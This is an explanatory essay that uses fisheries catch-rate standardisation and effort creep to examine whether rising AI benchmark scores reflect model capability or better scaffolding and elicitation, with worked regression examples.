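# Can Fisheries Catch-Rate Methods Separate AI Capability Growth from Better Elicitation?

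## Why can a catch rate or a benchmark score rise when the thing it measures has not?

Fisheries scientists usually cannot count the fish in a stock. Research surveys, in which a vessel fishes to the same plan every year, are expensive, and many fisheries have none. But commercial fleets often keep logbooks, which scientists use to calculate catch per unit effort (CPUE), the catch divided by the fishing effort, for example fish per thousand hooks. If boats catch half as many fish per thousand hooks as they did ten years ago, the simplest interpretation is that about half as many fish are left.

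People who track progress in artificial intelligence do something similar. They cannot determine a model's ability from its trained weights, so they set it tasks, count how many it completes, and plot the results against the models' release dates. They then treat a rising line as rising ability. Both measurements have the same weakness, which is that they depend on the equipment used as well as on the thing being measured, and the equipment improves from year to year.

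### The catch equation

The arithmetic behind CPUE is short. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, a working paper for the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, gives the standard catch equation:

$$C = qED$$

Here $C$ is the number of fish in the catch, $E$ the fishing effort, and $D$ the average density of fish on the fishing grounds. The remaining term, $q$, is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Dividing both sides by effort gives

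$$\text{CPUE} = \frac{C}{E} = qD$$

So CPUE follows the stock's abundance (its size or density) as long as $q$ is constant. Comparing two years makes the condition plainer:

$$\frac{\text{CPUE}_2}{\text{CPUE}_1} = \frac{q_2}{q_1} \times \frac{D_2}{D_1}$$

If catchability is the same in both years, it cancels when scientists compare the two catch rates, so they don't need to know its value.

Suppose a fleet catches 20 fish per thousand hooks, the same as twenty years ago. If $q$ has been constant, the stock has held steady. But if $q$ grew by 3% a year, it is now $1.03^{20} \approx 1.81$ times what it was, and density must have fallen to about 55% of its old level to produce the same catch rate. A 3% rate is in line with published estimates. *Effort creep in tuna fishery stock assessments* (Hoyle, 2023) cites a review by Palomares and Pauly of 51 estimates of how fast fleets become more effective,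 most of them between 2% and 4% a year.

The catch rates alone cannot show which of the two histories is true. They supply one number a year, the product $qD$, and the data cannot, even in principle, separate $q$ from $D$. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *Accounting for variable detection functions in temporal abundance modeling via transfer learning* (2026) makes the same point about counts of river fish. Unless some fish are marked and caught again, no amount of catch data will yield both the size of the population and the chance of catching one of its members. Analysts therefore assume that the chance is constant, but that assumption readily fails in rivers.

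### Fishing power and effort creep

Much of the movement in $q$ comes from the boats. Fishing power is how effectively a vessel catches fish relative to a standard vessel, a definition that Hoyle traces to Beverton and Holt in 1957. A boat with a fishing power of 1.2 takes 20% more fish than the standard boat would from the same grounds with the same number of hooks. Write $P$ for fishing power and $q_0$ for the catchability of the standard vessel, and the catch rate becomes

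$$\text{CPUE} = q_0 P D$$

Nominal effort, $E$, is the effort recorded in the logbook, in days or hooks. Effective effort, $PE$, is nominal effort multiplied by fishing power, $P$. Dividing the catch by effective effort gives $q_0 D$, which is again proportional to density, so the difficulty is estimating $P$. Scientists estimate as much of $P$ as they can by fitting a regression to the catch rates of many vessels, which is called standardisation.

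They miss the part called effort creep, which Hoyle defines as "an unquantified increase in fishing power over time". Analysts can correct for a new sonar if they know when each boat fitted it and roughly how much it adds to fishing power. But they have no record of the improvements that make up effort creep, so the abundance index overstates the stock by more each year.

A 1997 study of the Australian northern prawn fishery by Robins and colleagues, which Hoyle quotes, found that boats with satellite navigation (GPS) but no plotter gained 4% in fishing power over boats with neither. With a plotter, which draws the boat's track on a chart, the gain was 7% in the first year of use, 9% after a second and 12% after a third, although the equipment stayed the same. A register of who owned a plotter would have captured the first-year gain but missed the later increases, which came from skippers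 learning to use it.

Catchability also depends on the unit of effort. If a crew learns to deploy its gear more times in a day, its catchability rises when scientists measure effort in fishing days, but not when they measure it in deployments.

When stocks decline, creep can leave the catch rate falling, flat or rising, depending on how much efficiency improves. According to a study by Bell and colleagues that Hoyle cites, the world's wild marine catch per watt-day of fishing effort was lower in 2012 than in 1950, despite six decades of improving technology. The efficiency gains were too small to offset the loss of fish, so the catch rate fell, but by less than the stocks did. In other fisheries the gains can outweigh the loss, and Edgar and colleagues (2024) warn that better technology can raise CPUE while stocks decline.

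Catch rates can also stay high without better gear. Fish that gather in dense schools remain easy to catch as their numbers fall, because boats go wherever the remaining schools are. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability and write it as $\text{CPUE} = \alpha D^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ below 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the catch rate falls only by half when the stock shrinks to a quarter of its size. A fishery can have both hyperstability, which is described by $\beta$, and effort creep, which is a drift in $\alpha$ over time.

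### Models, scaffolds and scores

A language model is a large network of numerical weights that its developer sets by training. On its own, it turns text into more text. To repair a bug in a program, it needs software that shows it the code, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and lets it try again. This software, which supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries, is called a scaffold or harness. Claude Code and OpenHands are two well-known examples. A model running inside a scaffold is called an agent.

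A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, has 500 tasks, each a real issue from an open-source Python project. An agent resolves a task when its patch makes the project's hidden tests pass, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In *Model or Scaffold?*, a statistical study of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Bulut (2026) stresses that a run "is not a single system", because every run pairs a model with a scaffold. On tasks like these, neither the model nor the scaffold would score anything alone, much as a fish stock yields no catch without boats.

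Elicitation is the broader term for everything done to draw performance out of a trained model, including scaffolds, prompts, tools and token budgets (a token is a fragment of text, the unit in which models read and write). Underlying capability means what a model's trained weights achieve under one fixed method of elicitation. The definition is relative to a method because a task that needs tools can't be scored without a scaffold, so the scaffold can only be held constant.

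*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) observes that agent leaderboards typically give one accuracy figure per agent, which merges the model's contribution with the scaffold's. Its experiments ran the same models in several scaffolds on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research. For two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, picking the best scaffold separately for each task would have brought the score to 100%. No real agent could count on that score, because the calculation chooses each scaffold after the results are known. But it means that every task those models failed in one scaffold was one they could solve in another, so a failed task is poor evidence about the weights.

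Better elicitation alone can raise a score enough to look like a large gain in capability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. If the first score were plotted at one date and the second a year later, the chart would show the score nearly doubling even though the model's weights had not changed.

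### How elicitation gets into a trend

A time series of AI progress orders scores like these by the models' release dates. One of the most cited comes from the evaluation group METR, and its latest instalment is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The series would track changes in the models alone only if elicitation were equally good at every date.

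Elicitation effort is seldom equal across models. Starace notes that in the original time-horizon work, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less effort on the others. METR has been open about this and treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds. But the slope of those figures over time is reliable only if each one underestimates the model's capability by about the same amount.

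Sometimes the break is visible. On 12 February 2026 the research group Epoch AI made what its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, calls a major upgrade of its scaffolding, environments and token limits. It then re-tested key models, and their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI now leaves results from before the upgrade off its default graph. Had it simply carried on, with old models on the old setup and new models on the new one, readers would have seen a jump in ability in February 2026. (Three things changed at once, so the rise does not belong to the scaffold alone.)

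More often there is no such date, because new models arrive with new scaffolds and the two improve together. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of how agent scores have changed over time, finds that the era of the model and the era of the scaffold are too closely aligned in agentic benchmarks for anyone to attribute a gain cleanly to either. A fishery would have the same problem if its fleet replaced its sonar every time the stock changed.

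Pooling many benchmarks does not separate capability growth from better elicitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework that places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that analysts can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The framework estimates only a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it counts a gain from better scaffolding as higher model capability. For its own combined index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest result on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. This is a sensible way to capture the upper end of what a model can do, but a model tried in more settings has more chances at a high score.

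### One question, two directions

On a suitable scale, growth in a fishery's catch rate is roughly the sum of growth in catchability and growth in the stock. Growth in an AI benchmark score is likewise roughly the sum of growth in elicitation and growth in underlying capability. In both fields, the problem is to work out how much each part contributes.

In a fishery, the stock is often shrinking while the gear improves, so better gear hides the decline. Managers may think the stock is growing and allow heavy fishing when it is already in trouble. In AI, capability and elicitation are probably both improving, so the likely mistake is to overestimate how fast capability is growing.

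Confusing better elicitation with capability growth is a serious mistake for a forecaster, because the two have different causes and may not continue together. Better weights come from training, which takes computing power, data and research into training methods. Better elicitation comes from engineers who write tools and prompts, and from evaluators who pay for more tokens. It can take only a few engineer-weeks to build a good scaffold, which others can then copy, but once everyone uses it, it produces no further gain. Token budgets can keep growing for longer, but doubling the number of tokens also doubles the price.

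Suppose an index has risen by 10 points a year. If models supplied 8 of those points and elicitation 2, and elicitation then stalls, the index gains 40 points over the next five years. If the shares were 3 and 7, it gains 15, even though its past rise was identical. The reverse case is closer to the fishery: training gains could fade while scaffolds kept improving, and the slowdown would not be visible in the index for a while.

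Some of the growth is hard to assign to either capability or elicitation, even in principle. The second International AI Safety Report (2026) states that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power. Here, refinement counts as underlying capability because it changes the weights, while a bigger computing budget for the same weights counts as elicitation.

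There is little evidence so far that benchmark scores and underlying capability diverge. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. We would expect this pattern if tools had driven the acceleration. Epoch AI offers another possible explanation, that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at that kind of setup. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break confidently.

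Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast dated AI milestones and found that the public record could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, partly because evaluation protocols had changed. He writes that a benchmark result is not "an intrinsic property of a model", and that changing the scaffold can change the score while the underlying system stays the same.

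Fisheries scientists have worked on their version of this problem for decades, but searches of arXiv, the web and online forums found no application of catch-rate standardisation or effort-creep methods to AI benchmarks. The nearest borrowings from ecology they found were in two papers. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) scores text generators with estimators designed for marked and recaptured animals, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) adapts methods for counting unseen species to estimate what language models know.

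## How do fisheries scientists standardise catch rates?

A fleet's average catch rate can change even when the stock and every boat stay the same, because the better boats may do a larger or smaller share of the fishing. Maunder and Punt (2004), in *Standardizing catch and effort data*, describe a constant stock and two fishers, one of whom catches twice as much per day as the other. The better fisher does 80% of the fishing in the first year and 20% in the tenth. If the weaker one catches 1 tonne a day, the fleet's average falls from 1.8 tonnes a day to 1.2. Anyone who estimated the change in the stock by dividing total catch by total effort would wrongly conclude that it had shrunk by a third.

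The distortion can be much larger. In a chapter of Rivard's *Collected papers on stock assessment methods* (1988), Gavaris gives an example of a fishery with two parts. The catch rate doubles in each part from one year to the next, but the overall catch rate rises from 1.82 to 14.00 because nearly all the fishing in the poorer part has stopped.

To correct for this, fisheries scientists compare each boat with itself over time, and compare different boats only when they fish the same stock in the same period.

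### From a standard vessel to a regression

The method goes back to work by Gulland in 1956 and by Beverton and Holt in 1957. As Maunder and Punt describe it, Beverton and Holt's version starts with the choice of a standard vessel, $S$. The relative fishing power of any other vessel, $i$, is then

$$\text{RFP}_i = \frac{C_i / E_i}{C_S / E_S}$$

The catches and effort in this formula come only from the period when both vessels were in the fishery. They were then fishing the same stock, so density cancels and the ratio reflects the vessels. The standardised catch rate for year $t$ is

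$$I_t = \frac{\sum_i C_{t,i}}{\sum_i \text{RFP}_i \, E_{t,i}}$$

This is the year's total catch divided by its effective effort, measured in standard-vessel days. If the weaker of the two fishers is the standard, the better one has a relative fishing power of 2, and an average day of fishing is worth 1.8 standard days in the first year and 1.2 in the tenth. Dividing the catch rates of 1.8 and 1.2 by these values gives 1.0 in both years, which is correct for a constant stock.

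Maunder and Punt list the method's drawbacks: it needs a vessel that stayed in the fishery for many years, it does not extend easily to other influences such as month and area, and it gives no simple measure of how precise the index is.

Regression avoids these problems because the analyst estimates every vessel's fishing power at once from all the records. In *Estimation of the Relative Fishing Power of Individual Ships* (*ICNAF Research Bulletin*, 1966), Robson used it mainly to find the fishing powers themselves. Gavaris (1980) and Kimura (1981) used the same kind of model to get an index of abundance. Gavaris added an explicit assumption about the random errors, and Kimura allowed continuous variables alongside categories.

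Most analysts still use this model or an extension of it. The main current guide, *Catch per unit effort modelling for stock assessment* (Hoyle, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), reviews good practice and gives advice in 16 areas, from cleaning logbook data to using the finished index.

### The model

In its basic form the regression is

$$\ln(\text{CPUE}) = \mu + Y_t + V_i + A_a + S_s + \varepsilon$$

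Fisheries scientists model the logarithm of the catch rate because the influences on a catch rate multiply. A vessel's fishing power multiplies its catch rate by the same factor whether fish are plentiful or scarce, so it adds the same amount to the log catch rate every year. For example, a fishing power of 1.5 adds $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$.

$Y_t$ is the year effect, which all vessels share in year $t$. $V_i$ is the vessel effect, the log of vessel $i$'s fishing power, which stays the same in all years. $A_a$ and $S_s$ are the effects of fishing area and season. Including them keeps the stock from appearing to grow when the fleet moves to richer grounds or fishes more in the best months. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that made a trip better or worse than expected, such as weather and luck.

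The constant, $\mu$, is the expected log catch rate for one reference vessel in a reference year, area and season. The analyst sets the effects for these reference categories to zero. Otherwise the equation would have no unique solution, since adding any number to all the year effects and subtracting it from $\mu$ would leave every prediction unchanged.

The analyst then fits all the terms together, usually to thousands of records, and turns the year effects into an index by undoing the logarithm:

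$$I_t = \exp(Y_t)$$

An index of 0.8 means that density is 80% of what it was in the reference year. It gives no information about how many fish there are. (Maunder and Punt add half the squared standard error of $Y_t$ inside the exponential, a correction for the skew that comes with logarithms. It is small when there are many records.)

Trips that catch nothing need separate treatment, because zero has no logarithm. Scientists often fit two regressions, one for the probability of catching any fish and one for the catch rate on trips that catch some, and multiply their predictions.

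In *Use of a multiplicative model to estimate relative abundance*, Large fitted a model of this type to the catch rates of British beam trawlers fishing for sole in the western English Channel between 1972 and 1982. Year, vessel, area and season all had significant effects. Large also found interactions, where the effect of one factor depended on another. An interaction between year and vessel is awkward because the basic model gives each vessel one fishing power for the whole period. Maunder and Punt note that this interaction can arise when some fishers upgrade their equipment and others do not.

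### A worked example

Suppose a fishery has two vessels, A and B, in year 1. By year 2 the stock has fallen by 20%, A has left, and a new vessel, C, has arrived. The table gives their catches per day.

| | True density | Vessel A | Vessel B | Vessel C | Mean catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | – | 1.25 |
| Year 2 | 80 | – | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The mean catch rate rises by 20% while the stock falls by 20%. But vessel B fished in both years, and its catch rate fell from 1.50 to 1.20, the same 20% fall as the stock.

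The regression gives the same answer. With vessel A and year 1 as the reference categories, and area and season left out, there are four catch rates and four unknowns:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ln 1.00 &= \mu \\
\ln 1.50 &= \mu + V_B \\
\ln 1.20 &= \mu + Y_2 + V_B \\
\ln 1.80 &= \mu + Y_2 + V_C
\end{aligned}$$

The first line gives $\mu = 0$. Subtracting the second line from the third gives $Y_2 = \ln 0.8$, so the index for year 2 is 0.8. From the last line, vessel C then has $1.80 / 0.80 = 2.25$ times the fishing power of vessel A.

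All the information about the stock came from vessel B, because vessel C's catch rate, whatever its value, was used only to estimate C's own fishing power. In a real fishery too, when each vessel has its own term, a vessel that fished in only one year adds nothing to the comparison between years. The index is therefore sensitive to the vessels that stay. If luck had raised B's catch in year 2 by 10%, the index would have been 0.88. The comparison also assumes that B did not improve between the two years.

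### When no vessel fished in both years

Now remove vessel B's record for year 2. A and B fished in year 1, only C fished in year 2, and the third equation has gone. What remains for year 2 is

$$Y_2 + V_C = \ln 1.80$$

As with $q$ and $D$ in the catch equation, the data determine the combination of the two terms but not their separate values. Each row of the next table fits the catch rates perfectly.

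| Density in year 2 | Fishing power of C (A = 1) | Predicted catch rate of C |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 120 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 180 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The stock may have shrunk by a fifth or nearly doubled. Another thousand trips by vessel C would not help, since they would only measure the sum more precisely.

Some statistical methods will still produce an index here, but it can be misleading. Analysts often treat vessels as random effects, assuming that the vessel terms come from one bell-shaped distribution. This pulls the estimates for vessels with few records towards the fleet average, which is usually sensible. But in this example it amounts to assuming that C is no better than A and B were on average. The index would then be 1.47, implying a 47% rise when the stock had fallen by 20%. Hoyle and colleagues warn that the assumption fails when the vessels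 that join a fishery differ systematically from those that leave. They write that analysts may then prefer ordinary fixed effects or a random-effects model with more structure.

Several vessels can together provide the overlap between years. If B fished in years 1 and 2, and C in years 2 and 3, the regression can connect year 1 with year 3 through both. Gavaris notes that the model can work even when some parts of the fishery never overlap with the standard. But errors build up along a chain of vessels. Ten links with independent errors of 10% each give a total error of roughly 30%. If no vessel carries over from one year to the next, the series splits into two pieces whose levels can't be compared.

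Scientists can strengthen the links by analysing only a core fleet of vessels that were active for long enough or caught enough. Hoyle and colleagues consider such vessels more likely to fish and report consistently. They also warn that experienced crews may keep their catches up even as the stock declines.

### Measuring the creep from vessel turnover

Analysts can also use the regression to see how much the fleet improved because vessels joined or left. They fit the regression with and without vessel identifiers and compare the two indices.

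In the three-vessel example, the model without vessel effects gives an index of 1.20 for year 2, and the model with them gives 0.80. Their ratio, 1.5, is the growth in the fleet's average fishing power. With A's power as 1, the average rose from 1.25 in year 1, when A and B were fishing, to 1.875 in year 2, when B and C were, which is the same 1.5-fold increase.

Hoyle argues that turnover should raise fishing power in real fleets, because new vessels tend to have recent technology and the vessels that leave may be those with the lowest catch rates. He adds that the comparison usually underestimates total effort creep, because it leaves out improvements aboard vessels that stay. In tuna fisheries, where boats target several species, it can err in either direction. A new vessel that mainly targets albacore will look weak in an index for bigeye, however good its equipment.

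### Changes of target species

A crew can also change which species it targets. Hoyle and colleagues give the example of longline vessels, which set long lines of baited hooks. These vessels catch more swordfish with squid bait and light sticks on shallow lines in the afternoon, and more albacore with pilchard bait on deep lines in the morning. If a fleet switches from swordfish to albacore, its swordfish catch per thousand hooks will fall even if there are as many swordfish as before. Vessel effects do not correct for this when the same vessels make the switch.

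Logbooks often do not record which species a trip was targeting, so analysts try to infer it from the catch. One approach is to keep only the trips on which the species being assessed made up more than some share of the catch. But as the stock declines, more trips fall below the threshold and drop out. This leaves the trips that still found fish, so the index stays too high.

Another approach sorts trips into groups by the ratio of two species in the catch and adds the groups to the regression. If the analyst forms the groups over the whole period, a decline in the stock moves trips into the lower groups, and the regression removes part of that decline from the index along with the effect of changing targets. Forming the groups separately within each year avoids that problem, but the groups then don't change the index, because every year contains the same mix of them.

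Cluster analysis, which groups trips with similar mixes of species, works better when crews follow distinct tactics. It still uses a species' catch to explain that same catch, though Hoyle and colleagues report that this did little harm in simulations of moderately complex fisheries. They advise checking that the clusters match known fishing practices, because otherwise the analyst may mistake a change in abundance for a change in what crews target.

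### Which variables belong in the model?

The same danger applies to any covariate, meaning any explanatory variable in the model. Hoyle and colleagues separate catchability covariates, such as hook type, from density covariates, such as the water temperature that a species prefers. Both help explain the catch rates. To calculate the index, the analyst holds each catchability covariate at one value for every year, which removes its influence. Density covariates keep their actual values for each place and year, so their influence remains.

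Putting a variable in the wrong group biases the index. Suppose warmer years produce fewer young fish and the sea is warming. If the analyst treats temperature as a catchability covariate and holds it constant, the index will hide a real decline. The opposite mistake leaves a change in catchability in the index, where it can be mistaken for a change in the stock. The regression cannot show which group is right, because a variable such as temperature may affect both how many fish are present and how readily they bite. When the right group is uncertain, Hoyle and colleagues recommend calculating the index both ways.

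The basic model also assumes that density rises and falls in the same proportion in every area. If density is falling in one area and stable in another, a single year effect can't describe the whole stock. The review recommends predicting the catch rate for every area in every year, with the vessel and gear held constant, and then summing the predictions weighted by each area's size. This gives the same index as the year effects when the model contains no interactions with year and no density covariates that change over time.

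Statistical significance is a poor guide to which variables to include, since logbook datasets are so large that almost any variable passes the test. Hoyle and colleagues instead look at a variable's influence on the index, which depends on how strongly it affects catch rates and how much it changes from year to year. The moon's phase may strongly affect catches, but every year has about the same mix of phases, so leaving it out hardly alters the trend. Vessels nearly always differ in how well they catch fish, and fleets usually change over time, so their review advises keeping vessel identifiers, even if they fail a selection test, unless the analyst has confirmed that they do not influence the index. It also concludes that including the variables that affect catchability usually matters more than the type of model.

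### Does standardisation recover a known trend?

In a real fishery nobody knows the true trend, so researchers test the method on simulated data. Forrestal, Schirripa and colleagues (2018), in *Testing robustness of CPUE standardization and inclusion of environmental variables*, simulated the catches of blue marlin by the US longline fleet from 1986 to 2015, using the fleet's historical fishing locations and gear. They created four populations: one steady, one that fell by 70%, one with a mirror-image rise, and one that fluctuated. Eight experienced analysts then standardised the catch rates in whatever way they preferred, without knowing the species or the true trends. (Only five of them received the fluctuating population, which was a later addition.)

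Most of the models followed the general trend, but their accuracy varied widely. The table gives the errors of three analysts' models that used gear variables but no environmental data. Each index and each true population is scaled to its own average, so an error of 0.10 is about a tenth of the average population.

| Model | Hook type included? | Steady population | Falling population | Rising population |
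|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | No | 0.288 | 0.193 | 0.327 |
| Analyst 2, full model | Yes | 0.016 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Analyst 3 | Yes | 0.083 | 0.101 | 0.105 |

Much of the difference came from hook type. In 2004, regulations made the fleet change from J-shaped hooks to circle hooks, which caught fewer marlin. In models without hook type, the lower catch rates often appeared as a loss of fish, and several of these models showed the steady population declining.

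Several analysts had left hook type out because it failed a standard test that a variable should explain at least 5% of the variation. It failed because the change was so abrupt that the years before and after 2004 had almost no hooks in common, so the year effects could explain nearly everything that hook type could. This is close to the example in which no vessel fished in both years. The models that kept hook type could presumably separate its effect from the year effects because the change was not quite complete in the records, which also had categories for mixed and unknown hooks.

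Including hook type was not enough by itself. Analyst 2 included it, and the model was almost perfect for the steady population but had the largest errors in the table for the other two. For the falling population, Forrestal and colleagues traced some of the error to hook depth, which had increased as the stock declined, so the regression could not fully separate the two trends. They noticed this only because they knew the true population, which analysts of real fisheries never know.

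Adding sea temperature and oxygen lowered the average error in three of the four populations, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Forrestal and colleagues conclude that analysts should include known changes in a fishery in the model, whether or not statistical tests support including them. If the model cannot accommodate such a change, they suggest splitting the series there and treating the parts as separate indices. Hoyle and colleagues advise against splitting in most cases, because it discards the information that connects the two periods, and the stock assessment may then estimate an implausible jump in catchability between them. They prefer to construct several indices, each based on a stated assumption about how much catchability changed. This seems better because it shows the uncertainty about catchability as a range of possible trends.

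The simulation made standardisation easier in one respect, because catchability depended on the gear and the analysts had a record of the gear used each time a vessel set its line. The test therefore did not include effort creep.

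## What do they do when the whole fleet improves at once?

Standardisation compares vessels that fish the same stock in the same year, so it can measure only the differences between them. When every vessel improves by the same factor, the comparison does not show the improvement, and all of it ends up in the year effect.

To see this in the regression, let $G_t$ be the log of the improvement that all vessels have made by year $t$. With area and season left out, the model becomes

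$$\ln(\text{CPUE}) = \mu + (Y_t + G_t) + V_i + \varepsilon$$

Every record from year $t$ contains both $Y_t$ and $G_t$, so the regression can estimate only their sum. The resulting index is

$$I_t = \exp(Y_t + G_t)$$

which is relative density multiplied by the common improvement.

Suppose vessels A and B both fish in two years, and in each year A catches 1.00 tonne a day and B catches 1.50. The index is 1.0 in both years. A constant stock and a constant fleet would produce these numbers, but so would a 20% fall in density and a 25% rise in the fishing power of both boats ($0.80 \times 1.25 = 1$). In the earlier example, no vessel fished in both years, and adding one that did would have solved the problem. Here both vessels already fished in both years, and adding more vessels or trips will not help.

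The regression can still detect unequal improvement. If B's catch rate rises from 1.50 to 1.65 while A's stays at 1.00, B has improved by 10% relative to A. That could mean that B improved by 10%, that A became 9% worse, or that both improved while the stock shrank.

*Quantification of annual variations in fishing power due to vessel characteristics* (Mahévas, Sandon and Biseau, 2004) describes this confounding as the main drawback of the regression approach. Ignoring $G_t$ amounts to setting it to zero. Hoyle points out that, for tuna longliners, this would mean a 1970s vessel using 1970s techniques could match a modern vessel's catch rates today.

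### What vessel effects leave out

Vessel effects remove only the improvement that comes from vessel turnover. The estimates of this improvement that Hoyle collects for Japanese longliners in the western equatorial Pacific range from 0.5% to 2.2% a year. He thinks turnover probably accounts for less than half of the total improvement, particularly in recent decades.

The rest includes upgrades to boats that stay in the fleet, but some of the newer help comes from outside the boat. Skippers can download satellite maps of sea temperature and ocean colour, forecasts of currents, and the live positions of other ships. Purse seiners, which encircle schools of tuna with a large net, also set rafts adrift to attract fish, and many of these rafts now carry echo-sounders that send data by satellite. Fleets share so much of this information that Hoyle calls an individual vessel "almost irrelevant as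 a unit of search effort". Improvements like these can reach many boats at about the same time, and the regression then attributes the higher catch rates to more fish.

To separate $G_t$ from $Y_t$, analysts need information from outside the catch rates, or an assumption in its place.

### Equipment that some boats install first

A new device rarely reaches every boat at once. While only some boats have it, both groups fish the same stock, so analysts can attribute a change in their relative catch rates to the device. Comparisons of this kind produced the estimates of 4% to 12% gains from GPS and plotters in Australia's northern prawn fishery. Analysts can then use such an estimate to correct the index. If a plotter adds 7% to a boat's fishing power and half of an otherwise equal fleet has one, the fleet's average fishing power is 3.5% higher than it would be without plotters.

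The estimate depends on which boats install the device first. *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries* (Eigaard, 2010) traced the spread of GPS through the Danish trawler fleet and found that larger vessels adopted it sooner. A vessel effect removes any constant advantage that large boats have. But if their owners also bought better nets and sonars in the same years, the estimate for GPS will include some of those gains.

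The method also assumes that boats without the device gain nothing from it. If skippers with GPS share good fishing positions over the radio with skippers who don't have it, the comparison group's catch rates rise too, and the method underestimates how much the device helps.

Sometimes a device spreads too fast for its effect to be measured. Among the 25 French trawlers that Mahévas and colleagues studied, 2 had GPS in 1988, 16 in 1989 and 21 in 1990. The number of years a boat had used GPS explained only 0.04% of the variation in fishing power between boats. Twin trawls (two nets towed side by side) spread more slowly, reaching 13 of the boats by 1998, and years of use explained 30% of the variation. GPS may have done little for catches, since the skippers said it improved comfort and safety more than efficiency. But this comparison would show little effect even if GPS had helped a lot,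 because nearly every boat acquired it within two years.

Analysts also need to know when each boat installed each item, but they usually have dates only for major equipment. Hoyle notes that rapid adoption is a common problem with natural experiments, which is why researchers prefer randomised experiments.

### Measuring the fleet against a fixed standard

Another approach is to find something whose fishing power has not changed and compare the fleet with it. A research survey is the obvious candidate. Write $P_t$ for the fleet's fishing power in year $t$ and $P_S$ for the survey vessel's. Then

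$$\frac{\text{CPUE}_{\text{fleet},t}}{\text{CPUE}_{\text{survey},t}} = \frac{q_0 P_t D_t}{q_0 P_S D_t} = \frac{P_t}{P_S}$$

Fish density cancels out of the ratio, so if $P_S$ is constant, any trend in the ratio is a trend in the fleet's fishing power, including the part that all its vessels share.

Marchal, Ulrich and colleagues (2002), in *A comparison of three indices of fishing power on some demersal fisheries*, tried this and two alternatives on Danish, Dutch, English and Norwegian fleets in the North Sea. The fleets fished for cod, haddock, saithe, plaice and sole, and the data began as early as 1980 and ended in 1998.

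One alternative is to use reference vessels from the fleet instead of the survey. The analysts looked for vessels with good coverage of the period whose catchability was similar on average, had little random variation and showed no trend. They acknowledge that a set of vessels with constant catchability is unlikely to exist. Even if one did, catch rates could not confirm it, because vessels that improved in step would show the same rise in catch rates as vessels with constant catchability fishing a growing stock.

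The other alternative uses fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock, which stock assessments estimate partly from the ages of the fish in the catch. A vessel's share of the total catch gives its share of the fishing mortality, and dividing that by its effort gives its catchability. This method needs no survey or reference vessels, but it is partly circular because the assessments assumed constant catchability for the older age groups. Marchal and colleagues saw little sign that this assumption had distorted the mortality estimates, though they advised caution with the most recent years.

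The three methods agreed more closely on how fishing power varied with engine size than on how it varied from year to year. The table shows the correlations between their results for Dutch beam trawlers fishing for sole.

| Methods compared | Effect of horsepower, all vessels | Effect of year, up to 300 hp | Effect of year, over 300 hp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing mortality and reference vessels | 0.91 | 0.32 | −0.48 |
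| Fishing mortality and survey | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Reference vessels and survey | 0.78 | 0.41 | −0.41 |

The yearly correlations are imprecise because there are only eight years of Dutch data, and agreement on horsepower was poorer for the Danish fleets. Still, the pattern makes sense because powerful and weak boats fish the same stock in the same year, which makes the difference between them easy to estimate. The yearly change affects all boats, so each method can estimate it only by making its own assumption about what stayed constant.

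Different surveys can give different estimates of how a fleet's fishing power is changing. For English gill-netters catching cod, the estimated fishing power fell by 19% a year based on the English survey, but showed no significant trend based on an international survey. Surveys catch few fish compared with a commercial fleet, their results vary a lot, and they may not cover a stock's whole range.

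A trend in the ratio can also have causes other than better gear. Danish gill-netters became much better at catching plaice and sole after 1989, and Marchal and colleagues suggest this was because new rules kept large trawlers out of the area where many gill-netters fished. Elsewhere, fishing power rose for one species and stagnated or fell for another, probably because the crews had changed targets.

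Mahévas and colleagues had no usable survey of anglerfish, because the French trawl survey caught few of them and its coverage had changed. They instead used one commercial trawler that kept the same engine power and gear from 1983 to 1998 and caught anglerfish only as by-catch. They reasoned that a skipper who gets better at finding cod does not necessarily get better at catching anglerfish by accident.

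They first fitted a regression to this vessel's catch rates and used its year effects as the index of abundance. They then divided the catch rates of the 25 trawlers in the fleet by that index and fitted a second regression to the results. Because this division removes abundance, the year effects in the second regression should measure the fleet's fishing power.

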